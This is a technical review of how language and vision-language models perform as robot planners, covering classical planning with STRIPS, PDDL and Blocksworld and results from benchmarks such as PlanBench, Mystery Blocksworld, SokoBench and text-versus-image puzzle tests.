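# Multimodal language models as robots' planners: what tests of scene understanding and symbolic planning show

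## How a robot's plan is made and checked

A robot plan is a sequence of actions that takes a robot from its current situation to one that meets a goal, such as opening the cupboard, taking out the cup and setting it on the table. For decades engineers wrote down the situation and the goal in a formal notation, and a search program found the sequence. Since about 2022 researchers have tried replacing the search program with language models, and more recently with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text as input. A VLM can receive a photograph of a kitchen and a typed request and return a list of steps. The attempt can fail because the model misread the photograph, because it put sensible actions in an impossible order, or because the arm dropped the cup and the system did not detect it. Older planning research has precise terms for most of these faults.

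### From camera to gripper

Robots usually plan and act through a chain of components. Perception software uses camera images to identify which objects are present and how they relate to one another. A planner uses that description and the goal to choose high-level actions, which are named skills such as "pick up the cup". A controller for each skill then produces the low-level actions, which are small movements of the arm, gripper or base. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that each link in such a chain needs separate training for each domain, so the chain copes badly with objects and tasks outside that domain. A general model that already recognises most household objects is an obvious candidate to replace some of the links.

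A VLM can perceive the scene and leave the planning to a conventional program, or it can do both. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions directly into robot movements and does not need a written plan, which makes its choices hard to inspect. He and colleagues make the same criticism of both VLMs and VLAs that output actions directly, and add that such models do poorly on tasks with many steps.

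The distinction between choosing an action and performing it goes back at least to 1970. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and warned readers to keep an "operator" apart from its "routine". The operator is a description of an action, which the program applies to its model of the world while it searches for a plan. The robot moves only when it runs the routines, which are the code that makes it turn, go through a doorway or push a box.

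Planners then assume that every routine achieves exactly what its operator specifies. This assumption lets them ignore what happens while the routine runs. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) point out in *ViPlan*, a benchmark for planning from images, that real controllers fail and real surroundings change, so a robot also needs a way to check whether an action worked.

### States, actions and goals

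Most of these tests draw on classical planning, which describes the world with predicates, or statements about the scene that are true or false, such as "the red block is on the blue block". A state is the set of predicates that are true at one moment, and anything missing from the set counts as false. A goal is a set of predicates that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the predicates it makes true or false. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal is true.

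Blocksworld is the classic planning puzzle of rearranging stacked blocks into a goal arrangement, moving one block at a time. Its standard version has four actions and uses five predicates: on(x,y), ontable(x), clear(x), holding(x) and handempty. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the gripper is not holding it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for language models, states the same rules in plain English.

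| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x,y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x,y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty |

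The robot can take action *a* in state *s* if the action's preconditions all hold in that state, pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The new state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is the old state without the facts the action makes false, plus the facts it makes true.

An earlier system by Green, which treated planning as pure theorem proving, needed extra axioms to state everything an action left unchanged, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot drives somewhere else. Nilsson and Fikes improved on this by dropping those axioms and assuming that whatever an operator's description leaves out stays the same.

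The standard notation today, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), keeps that rule. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition that year, so that different teams' programs could attempt the same problems. They wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice on how to solve problems in it. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file holds the predicates and actions, and the same file serves every Blocksworld puzzle. The problem file lists the objects, starting state and goal of one puzzle. A symbolic planner, a conventional search program such as Fast Downward, takes both files and looks for a plan.

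### Three blocks, worked through

Suppose block C sits on block A, blocks A and B stand on the table, and the gripper is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In symbols, the starting state is on(C,A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C) and handempty, and the goal is on(A,B) and on(B,C). Facts missing from the starting state count as false, so clear(A) is false, and the robot must move C before it can pick up A. Six actions solve the problem.

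| Step | Action | What must be true first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(C,A) | on(C,A), clear(C), handempty | holding(C), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | holding(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | clear(B), ontable(B), handempty | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
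| 4 | stack(B,C) | holding(B), clear(C) | on(B,C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | clear(A), ontable(A), handempty | holding(A), on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(B) |
| 6 | stack(A,B) | holding(A), clear(B) | on(A,B), on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

Checking a plan requires no search. A program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, computes the next state, and repeats this for each remaining action. If every action passes and the last state contains the whole goal, the plan is valid. Step 6 leaves both on(A,B) and on(B,C) true, so this plan is valid. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe such a program in *VAL*, and many studies still use it. They first built it for an international planning competition, where it validated several thousand plans, and later versions also suggest repairs for faulty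 plans.

A plan fails the check if it contains an illegal action or ends before reaching the goal. If it begins pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(A), the first two actions are legal, but the third is not, because C is still on A and clear(A) is false. If it stops after step 4 of the table, every action is legal, but only half of the goal is met.

This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman (1973), whose MIT thesis presented HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. Early planners that finished one part of the goal before starting on the next handled it badly. *Blocks World*, a teaching text on these methods, traces the steps. Such a planner clears A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. To move B onto C, it then has to take A off again and put it down. After stacking B on C, it picks A up a second time and puts it back on B. The whole plan takes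 ten actions, four of which cancel out. Starting with the other half of the goal is no better, since putting B onto C first leaves A under both.

The ten-action plan is clumsy but valid, and most tests of language models would accept it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) counts any valid plan as a solution, a standard that planning researchers call satisficing. Optimal planning, which requires the shortest or lowest-cost plan, is much harder. Valmeekam and colleagues count as a success a GPT-4 plan that takes six actions to solve a problem that needs four, moving a block that was not in the way. They test for the lowest-cost plan separately.

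Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners offer guarantees of soundness and completeness, which language models lack. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. Checking a model's plans with VAL and discarding the invalid ones makes up for the lack of soundness, but no similar step ensures that the model finds a plan when one exists.

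VAL can only check a plan against the starting state in the file, so the check doesn't help if the file describes the table incorrectly.

### Where the blocks came from

Artificial intelligence researchers first used blocks to study vision. Minsky and Papert (1973) describe this early work in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency. More than a decade earlier, L. Roberts had analysed photographs of flat-sided solid objects. In 1965 and 1966, researchers at Minsky and Papert's MIT laboratory wrote programs that used a camera to build towers from real blocks, which were well lit and did not hide one another. Minsky and Papert called the blocks world a "culture medium for ideas about vision". By 1973 researchers were also using it to study language. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, took typed English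 instructions about simulated blocks. Minsky and Papert already wanted to move on to circuit boards, which have curves and coloured stripes.

Planning researchers kept using blocks problems but stopped working from camera images. STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described actions by their preconditions and effects, and in 1998 PDDL made a close descendant of that scheme a shared standard. In this tradition, the planner is given the state as symbols and doesn't have to work it out from images.

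In *Blocks World*, a web page about their years of work on the puzzle, John Slaney and Thiébaux write that it has been the most frequently used example in the planning literature since the 1960s because it is clear and simple. They call it a domain "of little direct practical significance", but defend studying it on the grounds that artificial domains allow both mathematical theorems and systematic experiments. *Benchmark Problems*, an account of the test sets that planning researchers use, adds that the parts of a Blocksworld goal can interfere with each other, as they do in Sussman's problem, and that anyone can make a harder puzzle by adding blocks.

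Tests of VLMs include camera input, but they do not all use the same rules. In Merler and colleagues' test, a single action moves a block from one column to another, so the three-block problem takes three actions instead of the standard version's six. Plan lengths from different Blocksworld tests are therefore not directly comparable, and success rates should be compared with some care.

### Three jobs for the model

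In direct planning, the model itself outputs the next action or the whole plan. Given a photograph of the three blocks, the goal and the permitted actions, it must produce a plan like the six steps above without using a symbolic planner.

The other two arrangements keep the symbolic planner and use the model to supply its input. Grounding means working out from images which predicates are true. A model used as a grounder does only this, by answering yes-or-no questions. Merler and colleagues supply the domain file and the list of objects, and a template turns each predicate into a question such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?". With the five predicates above, three blocks give sixteen questions: six about which block is on which, three each for ontable, clear and holding, and one about the gripper. The answers make up the starting state, and Fast Downward finds a plan from it. The model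 answers questions about an action's preconditions before the action and about its effects afterwards. If an answer conflicts with what the action's definition predicts, the system asks all the questions again and makes a new plan.

A model used as a formalizer writes the whole PDDL problem file, and a symbolic planner solves it. This involves more than grounding, because the model must also decide which objects exist and turn an English instruction into a formal goal. He et al. score the file at three levels. First, it must compile, which it cannot do if a predicate is misspelt. Second, the planner must find a plan, which is impossible if the goal requires both A on B and B on A. Third, the plan must work from the true starting state. A file that wrongly puts C on the table passes the first two levels but fails the third.

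The formalizer and grounder roles can overlap. In one of the five formalizer methods that He and colleagues tried, the model judges each possible predicate in a separate call, much as a grounder would, before it writes the file.

### Looking again, and what the camera cannot show

A system works in a closed loop if the model sees the result of each action and can change its plan. In an open loop, the model commits to its plan at the start. The direct-planning baseline of He and colleagues runs in an open loop, with the model writing the complete plan once. Merler and colleagues test direct planning in which the model receives a new image after every action. In some of their variants, the model writes a complete plan each time, but the robot carries out only the first action.

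Letting only one system replan can skew a comparison. Merler and colleagues criticise an earlier study, DKPROMPT, which reported a large advantage for a VLM paired with a symbolic planner over a VLM planning alone. Only the paired system could replan when an action went wrong, so this ability may account for part of its advantage.

The other complication is partial observability, meaning that the camera shows only part of what the plan depends on. One picture is usually enough for three blocks on a table, but in a kitchen the cup may be inside a closed cupboard, where the model can't see it however well it reads the image. He and colleagues supply several images that show everything relevant only when combined. For their household tasks, Merler and colleagues take the facts that are out of view from the simulator's records and give them to both the direct planner and the grounder. They explain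 that the model would otherwise have to do a great deal of exploring. A physical robot in an unfamiliar house has no such records.

The same household tasks also don't simulate the arm's movements. The simulator jumps straight to the result of each action, but varies where objects land so that some actions fail, giving the model occasional failures to detect. If the model chooses an action whose preconditions are false, the simulator refuses it, reports the refusal and changes nothing, whereas the same mistake in a real kitchen could have consequences.

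### What a score can be a score of

Planning from images requires at least four abilities: reading the scene, choosing actions, carrying them out and noticing failure. Few tests require the model to have all four.

| Test | Reads the scene | Chooses the actions | Carries them out | Notices failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in PDDL text (Corrêa and colleagues) | Given in the file | Model | Nobody | Not tested |
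| Direct planning, open loop (He and colleagues) | Model | Model | Nobody | Not tested |
| Formalizer (He and colleagues) | Model | Symbolic planner | Nobody | Not tested |
| Direct planning, closed loop (Merler and colleagues) | Model | Model | Simulator | Model, with reports of refused actions |
| Grounder (Merler and colleagues) | Model | Symbolic planner | Simulator | Model, with reports of refused actions |
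| VLA on a physical robot | Model | Model | Model | Model, if it receives new images |

A failure in any column can make the whole task fail, and the success rate doesn't show which column was responsible. A model can score high on the first row even if it cannot tell which block is on top, and a low score on the last row may reflect only a weak grip. So a success rate can count for or against a model's ability to plan only once we know which of reading the scene, choosing the actions, carrying them out and noticing failure the test measured.

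## Planning tests given in text

Most early tests of planning in language models described the state in text, either as English sentences or as a PDDL file. The model received an accurate starting state and did not have to interpret an image. A model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed with a photograph of the same scene. The significance of a success depends on how hard the puzzle was, which in Blocksworld depends on whether any valid plan is accepted.

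### How hard Blocksworld is

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, analysed a version with a single kind of move, which takes a clear block to the table or onto another clear block. A crude method solves every solvable problem of this kind by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so *m* blocks need at most 2*m* moves, and a program can write out the plan almost as fast as it can read the problem. In the four-action version each move takes two actions, so each block needs at most four.

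Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Suppose *q* of the *m* blocks are already where they belong. Each of the others must move at least once, so any plan needs at least *m* − *q* moves. Some blocks must move twice because of what Gupta and Nau call a deadlock. Say A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is A on E and D on C. A cannot go to E while D is there, and D cannot go to C while A is there, so one of them has to wait on the table. With a single deadlock, it makes no difference which. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one well-chosen block can break several at once, and Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is then NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow. The shortest plan has *m* − *q* + *r* moves, where *r* is the smallest number of waiting moves needed to break every deadlock.

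Sussman's anomaly, the three-block puzzle that defeated early planners, contains no deadlock. It can be solved by moving each block once, first C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Gupta and Nau give a simple procedure that finds the shortest plan whenever there are no deadlocks and never uses more than twice the minimum number of moves when there are. A specialised program on John Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World* page finds shortest plans even with deadlocks, for up to about 150 blocks.

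A model that returns a valid plan for a hundred blocks has shown that it can work out from a list of facts which block is on which, keep track of where it has put things, and write several hundred legal actions without a mistake. It has not shown that it can search, because a crude recipe is enough to produce such a plan. A robot's planner needs those abilities, and language models lacked them until recently, but a short conventional program has them too. Better evidence of search would come from finding the shortest plans for problems full of deadlocks, or from solving problems in domains that have no crude recipe.

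### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

When Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench in 2022, most claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model worked out a plan or remembered it. PlanBench uses Blocksworld and Logistics, a delivery domain, so that software can check every answer. Of its eight kinds of question, one asks for any valid plan and another for an optimal plan. The other six are simpler and ask, for example, whether a given plan will work or what the state will be after a few actions.

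They also made disguised versions, replacing the names of actions and predicates with misleading words or random strings. The best known, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic as the original, so the disguise makes no difference to a symbolic planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names.

Disguising the words in Blocksworld problems greatly lowered language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists the scores of ten models on 600 problems of three to five blocks. The best, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. On Mystery Blocksworld no model reached 5%, and most solved nothing unless the prompt included a worked example. The researchers then told GPT-4 which disguised word stood for which ordinary one. Language models translate well, so a model that could translate the problems and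 then solve them should have recovered most of the difference, but GPT-4 solved only 10%.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory at Arizona State University, states the sceptical view most firmly. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Because even that performance collapsed when things in the problems were renamed, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving plans that resembled the problem rather than working them out.

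Kambhampati and colleagues also made a theoretical argument. A language model takes the same time to produce its next word whether the question is easy or hard. They argued that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning, because hard problems need more computation than easy ones. The argument holds for a single word but is much weaker for a model that writes out pages of working before it answers, because it can write more pages for a harder problem. They anticipated this objection and replied in a footnote that step-by-step prompting changes the question.

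People had come to believe otherwise, they said, partly because many papers mistook general knowledge about a task for an executable plan. A model that can easily list what goes into a wedding may still be unable to put the items in an order in which no step undoes another. Models also did badly at checking their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

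The LLM-Modulo framework tries to correct language models' planning errors by having outside critics, such as the validator VAL, test each plan the model proposes. If a plan fails, the model tries again using the critics' feedback, and the system outputs only a plan that passes. Unlike a model used as a grounder or formalizer, the model here still writes the plan itself, so the system succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a good one.

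### o1, the first reasoning model on PlanBench

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on PlanBench within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. In case the Mystery wording had leaked into the training data, they also tested a version that used random strings instead. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, while earlier models had solved none.

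o1-preview's weaknesses appeared outside the standard set. On 110 undisguised problems with six to twenty blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. In another test, 100 small problems were made impossible by adding one contradictory condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it also called 11.5% of solvable ones impossible.

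Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and colleagues had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but they described o1 as an "approximate reasoner". Their advice hardly changed. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a longer evaluation of the o1 models, recommends using them inside the LLM-Modulo loop, where their guesses would be better but still fallible. By the end of 2024, the sceptics' own data showed that o1 could plan, though unreliably, expensively and with no guarantee of a correct plan.

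### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, generating 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition so that no model could have seen the answers. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's standard set. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt, without tools, and VAL checked the plan. Three classical planners, run for comparison, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding good plans that need not be optimal.

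| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
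| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-5 also produced the longest valid plan, a 1,729-step plan for the lift that a single illegal action would have invalidated.

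Gemini 3.1 Pro solved eleven more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but it won in four domains and lost in the other four. Childsnack and Spanner alone put it 36 tasks ahead, and Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do especially well where the solution repeats a pattern. In Rovers, it solved about half as many tasks as the planner. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain would have solved 253 tasks. With a different mix of domains, Scorpion Maidu could easily have come out ahead, so "outperform" seems a little strong and "rival" more accurate.

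Sokoban is especially informative because no crude recipe solves it. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of these tasks and Scorpion Maidu almost half. Blocksworld does have a crude recipe, which is to unstack everything onto the table and build from scratch. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini's reasoning and often found it doing this. Its 34 solved Blocksworld tasks therefore show that it can keep track of the blocks accurately, but give little evidence about its ability to search for a plan.

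### Recognising a domain in disguise

For the disguised versions, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245 and within three of Scorpion Maidu's total. GPT-5's total fell by a quarter, DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1's fell from 20 to zero. Sensitivity to names was the sceptics' best evidence of retrieval, and the strongest model now shows little of it.

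Gemini's reasoning shows that it often identified the disguised domain from its structure, noticing for example that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It did so consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four. Nothing in these results suggests that recognition explains the score, though. If it did, the disguise should have hurt the recognised domains less, but the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. With one attempt per task, differences this small are partly noise (its Transport score rose by four under the disguise).

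Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The planners' clearest remaining advantage is efficiency. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the planners use orders of magnitude less energy.

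### Shortest plans

Any valid plan counted in that test. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They generated Blocksworld problems in four sets. In three of them, each starting tower holds at most one goal block, meaning a block that belongs in the tower the model has to build. The shortest plan then has a simple formula:

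C = Σ 2·depth(*b*) + 2(|T| − 1)

Here T is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks sitting on top of goal block *b*. Each covering block takes two actions, to lift it and put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest takes two more, to lift it and stack it.

The paper reports that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is true of most of the problems it solved, but the appendix also gives the number it did not solve.

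| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid plan | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest plan | LAMA, valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge (height, width and goals all grow) | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Harvest (more towers and goal blocks) | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High Towers (one goal block, ever taller towers) | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest (two goal blocks per tower) | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

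Gemini 3 Pro solved 61 of 174 problems. (The body of the paper gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, which does not match these counts.) The problems grow very large, so a low score is unsurprising, and LAMA solved only 24. But LAMA had 60 seconds per problem here, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, where it solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks. The "computational hard walls" that Bohnet and colleagues describe for classical planners are therefore partly a result of the short time limit.

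In the first three sets, every block that has to move moves exactly once, so in Gupta and Nau's terms the problems contain no deadlocks, which are the only thing that makes shortest plans hard to find in Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Pro does better than the crude recipe, since it leaves alone the blocks that are not in the way, but the study does not show that it can find shortest plans when there are deadlocks. When two goal blocks shared a tower, most of its valid plans were about a quarter to a third longer than the minimum, and LAMA found shorter plans for the problems with eight and ten towers.

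Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or stacking. Over the first three sets, Gemini 3 Pro solved 41 problems in this form and 43 in the original, which supports the finding that names matter much less than they did. On the problems it solved, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works through the towers block by block. Because token use grows with the length of the plan, the result would also answer Kambhampati's point about constant time, at least for this model.

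### Miscounting a corridor

Reasoning models can fail even at a much simpler puzzle. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. The only correct solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. They drew 80 corridors in text characters, from 5 to 100 squares long and in four orientations, and gave each one eight times to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss-120B. Accuracy dropped once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and was close to zero in the longest corridors.

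Monti and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the errors come from miscounting, although they suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". If a model miscounts with probability *p* at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability (1 − *p*)^ℓ. At a 2% error rate, that probability is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. Many of the wrong answers had the right direction but the wrong stopping point.

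A further test used GPT-5-mini as a formalizer, which helped only modestly. Of the 320 runs, 7 failed on syntax, and nearly all the rest produced a file that the planner could solve. But the file too often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned a plan that was correct for that length but would have stopped the robot short.

The 25-move limit can't be general, because models tested by Corrêa and colleagues produced valid plans hundreds of steps long. Model size and output length may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B are smaller than the strongest models in that study, and Monti and colleagues capped their output at 32,768 tokens. But DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, so the input format probably matters more. A PDDL file gives every square its own name, whereas a model has to count the squares in a corridor drawn as a row of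 identical symbols.

### Acting through tools

In all these tests, the model writes a plan and never sees the result. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) instead connected OpenAI's o3 model to a simulated Blocksworld through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets models call outside software. The model could ask for the rules and the current state, submit a plan for checking, and carry out the four actions one at a time. Whenever the simulator rejected an action, it returned an explanation.

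Each of the 50 scenarios was run once, with ten in every category, so one scenario changes a category's success rate by ten percentage points. o3 succeeded in 80% of the basic scenarios and in 70% of those where it first had to move blocks out of the way. It also succeeded in 70% when blocks came in different sizes and a larger one could not go on a smaller one. That category includes the Towers of Hanoi, and Gupta and Nau showed that with limited table space and blocks of different sizes, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. When the model could see the names of only the top two blocks in each stack, it succeeded in 60% of scenarios, needed about three planning attempts per scenario, and for the first time called tools with the wrong block names. Each of those scenarios took eleven minutes and cost 63 cents on average.

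The ten impossible scenarios were o3's best category, and it recognised all ten. This looks like a large improvement over o1-preview, which scored 27% on that kind of question. The checking tool, which explains why a plan breaks the rules, must have helped. A tendency to call problems impossible might also have helped, since o3 sometimes did so with solvable ones.

Models did much worse in a larger and stricter study, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). It described 50 tasks in English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The study ran 1,800 episodes with four models, including the older, lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the whole plan. When models acted step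 by step through tools, none solved more than 40%. Across the study, models recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of episodes.

The drop from 78% to 40% is odd, because acting cannot be harder than planning on paper. An agent can always ask for the full description, make the same plan, and then execute it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this formally and conclude that the shortfall comes from the agent. The agents mostly acted without first checking the current state, and most failures came from an illegal action, which ended the episode at once. A robot that acts without first checking its surroundings has the same problem.

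### What remains of the "cannot plan" argument

The argument fitted the evidence on GPT-4 in early 2024 well, but it is now false of language models in general. A model that solves 231 out of 360 newly generated problems with random names is not retrieving stored plans in any useful sense. The newest model in any of these studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

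It also looks less likely that the models fail because they lack an internal model of the world, as some researchers have suggested. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined the internal activations of models trained on valid plans. A linear classifier could determine from those activations whether an action was legal and whether some of the predicates were true. In some cases the activations separated legal from illegal actions even when the model's output did not.

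The evidence on self-checking is mixed. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues that a model can improve its plans by criticizing them, based on tests that include Blocksworld and its Mystery version. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that adding a critic, or a memory of past mistakes, did not improve on a plain loop of reasoning and acting.

The practical half of Kambhampati and colleagues' argument, that an outside validator should check a robot's plans, has held up much better. No language model guarantees a valid plan, success rates still fall as problems get larger, and the weaker models still write plans for unreachable goals. A validator takes very little computation and catches every illegal action that its description of the world covers, so the present evidence supports using one.

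### What text leaves out

None of these tests measures whether a model can read a scene, because the prompt supplies the facts. SokoBench suggests that models may have trouble when they must extract even one fact themselves, in this case the length of a straight line.

Actions in these tests also never fail by accident, so a model can compute every later state in advance and never needs to check it. On a real robot, a 1,729-step plan would have to keep working whenever the gripper slipped.

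The tests also include almost no hidden objects. Only Jobs and colleagues concealed part of the state, and the input still gave the height of each stack and showed which blocks were unidentified.

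## The same puzzles given as text and as pictures

To test whether a model can get the facts of a puzzle from an image, researchers give it the same puzzle as text and as a picture, with the same rules, goal and program for checking the answer. Any plan that solves one version also solves the other, so a difference in accuracy comes from how the model reads the puzzle.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, call this difference the visual cost:

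visual cost = accuracy from text − accuracy from pictures

A model's score can drop only slightly from text puzzles to picture puzzles because it plans poorly, even if it often misreads the pictures. Suppose a model always reads text correctly, reads a picture correctly with probability *r*, and finds a valid plan with probability *p* once it has read the puzzle correctly. It solves a fraction *p* of the text puzzles and *rp* of the picture puzzles, so its score drops by *p*(1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, the drop is 45 percentage points for a strong planner (*p* = 0.9) and 5 points for a weak one (*p* = 0.1), although both misread half the pictures. If a model cannot plan at all, the drop is zero for any *r*.

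Models also misread text, so the text version of a puzzle is not a perfect reference. In SokoBench, for example, they miscounted the squares in the corridors. Some household tests blank out or remove the image as a control, which shows whether a model uses the picture at all but not how well it reads the picture.

### Mazes and blocks

*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early experiment of this kind. In its mazes, a character must cross a grid of 3×3 to 8×8 squares without stepping into a hole. Its Blocksworld problems show three to five coloured blocks in photo-realistic images and take one to seven moves to solve. GPT-4o did best of the nine models tested, but its success rate fell from 68% on the smallest mazes to 23% on the largest, and from 71% on one-move block problems to 3% on seven-move ones.

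Four simpler tasks tested the steps that lead up to a plan. The model had to describe one object, relate two objects, match the image to a description, and predict the result of a list of moves. GPT-4o named the colour of a block at a given position 95% of the time. It was right 58% of the time about whether a given maze square was safe, when guessing would give 50%.

Wu and colleagues then replaced every image with a written description or, for the mazes, a table. Accuracy rose on every task, but Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision still did poorly on those that needed reasoning. The team concluded from this that the models of the time had trouble with both seeing and planning. Because these models planned badly even from text, the gap between their text and picture scores probably understated how badly they read the pictures.

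Replacing a picture with a paragraph changes many things at once, including the order of the facts and whether each square has a name. The VSP result shows that using pictures lowered accuracy, but not which feature of the pictures was responsible.

### Line puzzles on a grid

*SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test based on the rules of the video game *The Witness*. The player draws one unbroken line along the edges of a small grid, from a start point to an end point. Depending on the symbols in the grid, the line must also pass through every dot, avoid gaps, separate stones of different colours, touch as many sides of a cell as the cell has triangles, and enclose regions of given shapes. Human solvers got 98 out of 100 puzzles right.

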